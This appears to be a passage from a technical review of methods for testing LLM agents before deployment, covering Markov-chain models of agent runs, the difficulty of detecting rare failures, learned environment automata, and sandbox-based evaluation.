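Approving an agent before deployment is harder because a closed-loop model describes one agent with one set of instructions, and changing a sentence in the prompt can change the agent's behaviour as much as retraining can. ATLAS's chains are narrower still because each describes a single task, and a deployed agent would receive many tasks that no chain covers.

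Rare failures are the biggest obstacle. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. If none of the 20 runs fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 14%. A chain can give a better estimate when the failure consists of several more common steps, as with the cart, because it combines the probabilities of those steps. This works only if the labels capture everything that links the steps, and it doesn't help when a single unusual command causes the failure.

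On seven controlled collections of runs, Tran-Truong and Le's chains predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps to within 0.053 of the result in held-out runs. An error of that size is small enough for comparing agents that differ widely, but too large for checking a 2% limit. They have not yet tested the method on raw recordings from tau-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, or from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

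### Testing a new agent on a learned environment

An automaton model of the environment would avoid some of these problems, since testers could reuse it after changing the prompt or the language model. Nobody appears to have learned such a model from recordings of language-model agents and then used it to test a new agent.

The closest work, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), extends COOL-MC to language models but uses a handwritten MDP instead of a learned one. The program describes each state in words and prompts the language model for an action, then builds and checks the resulting Markov chain as COOL-MC does for other networks. The tasks were small, such as crossing a frozen lake or driving a taxi without running out of fuel. The language model received only the current state, and fixed random seeds made its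 answers repeatable. The result is exact under these conditions, but most deployed agents keep a history of earlier steps and vary their answers.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to help infer how small test environments work, then plans actions with the resulting model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention that IOAlergia could learn an MDP from their recordings, but they haven't tried it. The paper on runtime safety certificates does not combine the logs of several agents in the same environment, leaving that to future work.

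An agent built on a language model reads text, but a learned automaton produces only labels. If the automaton predicts "order found", the tester still has to give the agent a realistic reply from the order system. A program could reuse a recorded reply with the same label, but the customer's name or the price might contradict what the agent read earlier. The agent may also write a command that no recording contains.

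Testers can avoid both difficulties by using a sandbox, a separate copy of the software that they can reset. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes some evaluations that run the agent in a live environment like this and others that compare its actions with fixed recordings. The recordings cannot show what would have followed a different action. A learned environment model could help by predicting this, particularly when the real system is too costly or dangerous to copy, but testers would have to confirm any important prediction on the real software.
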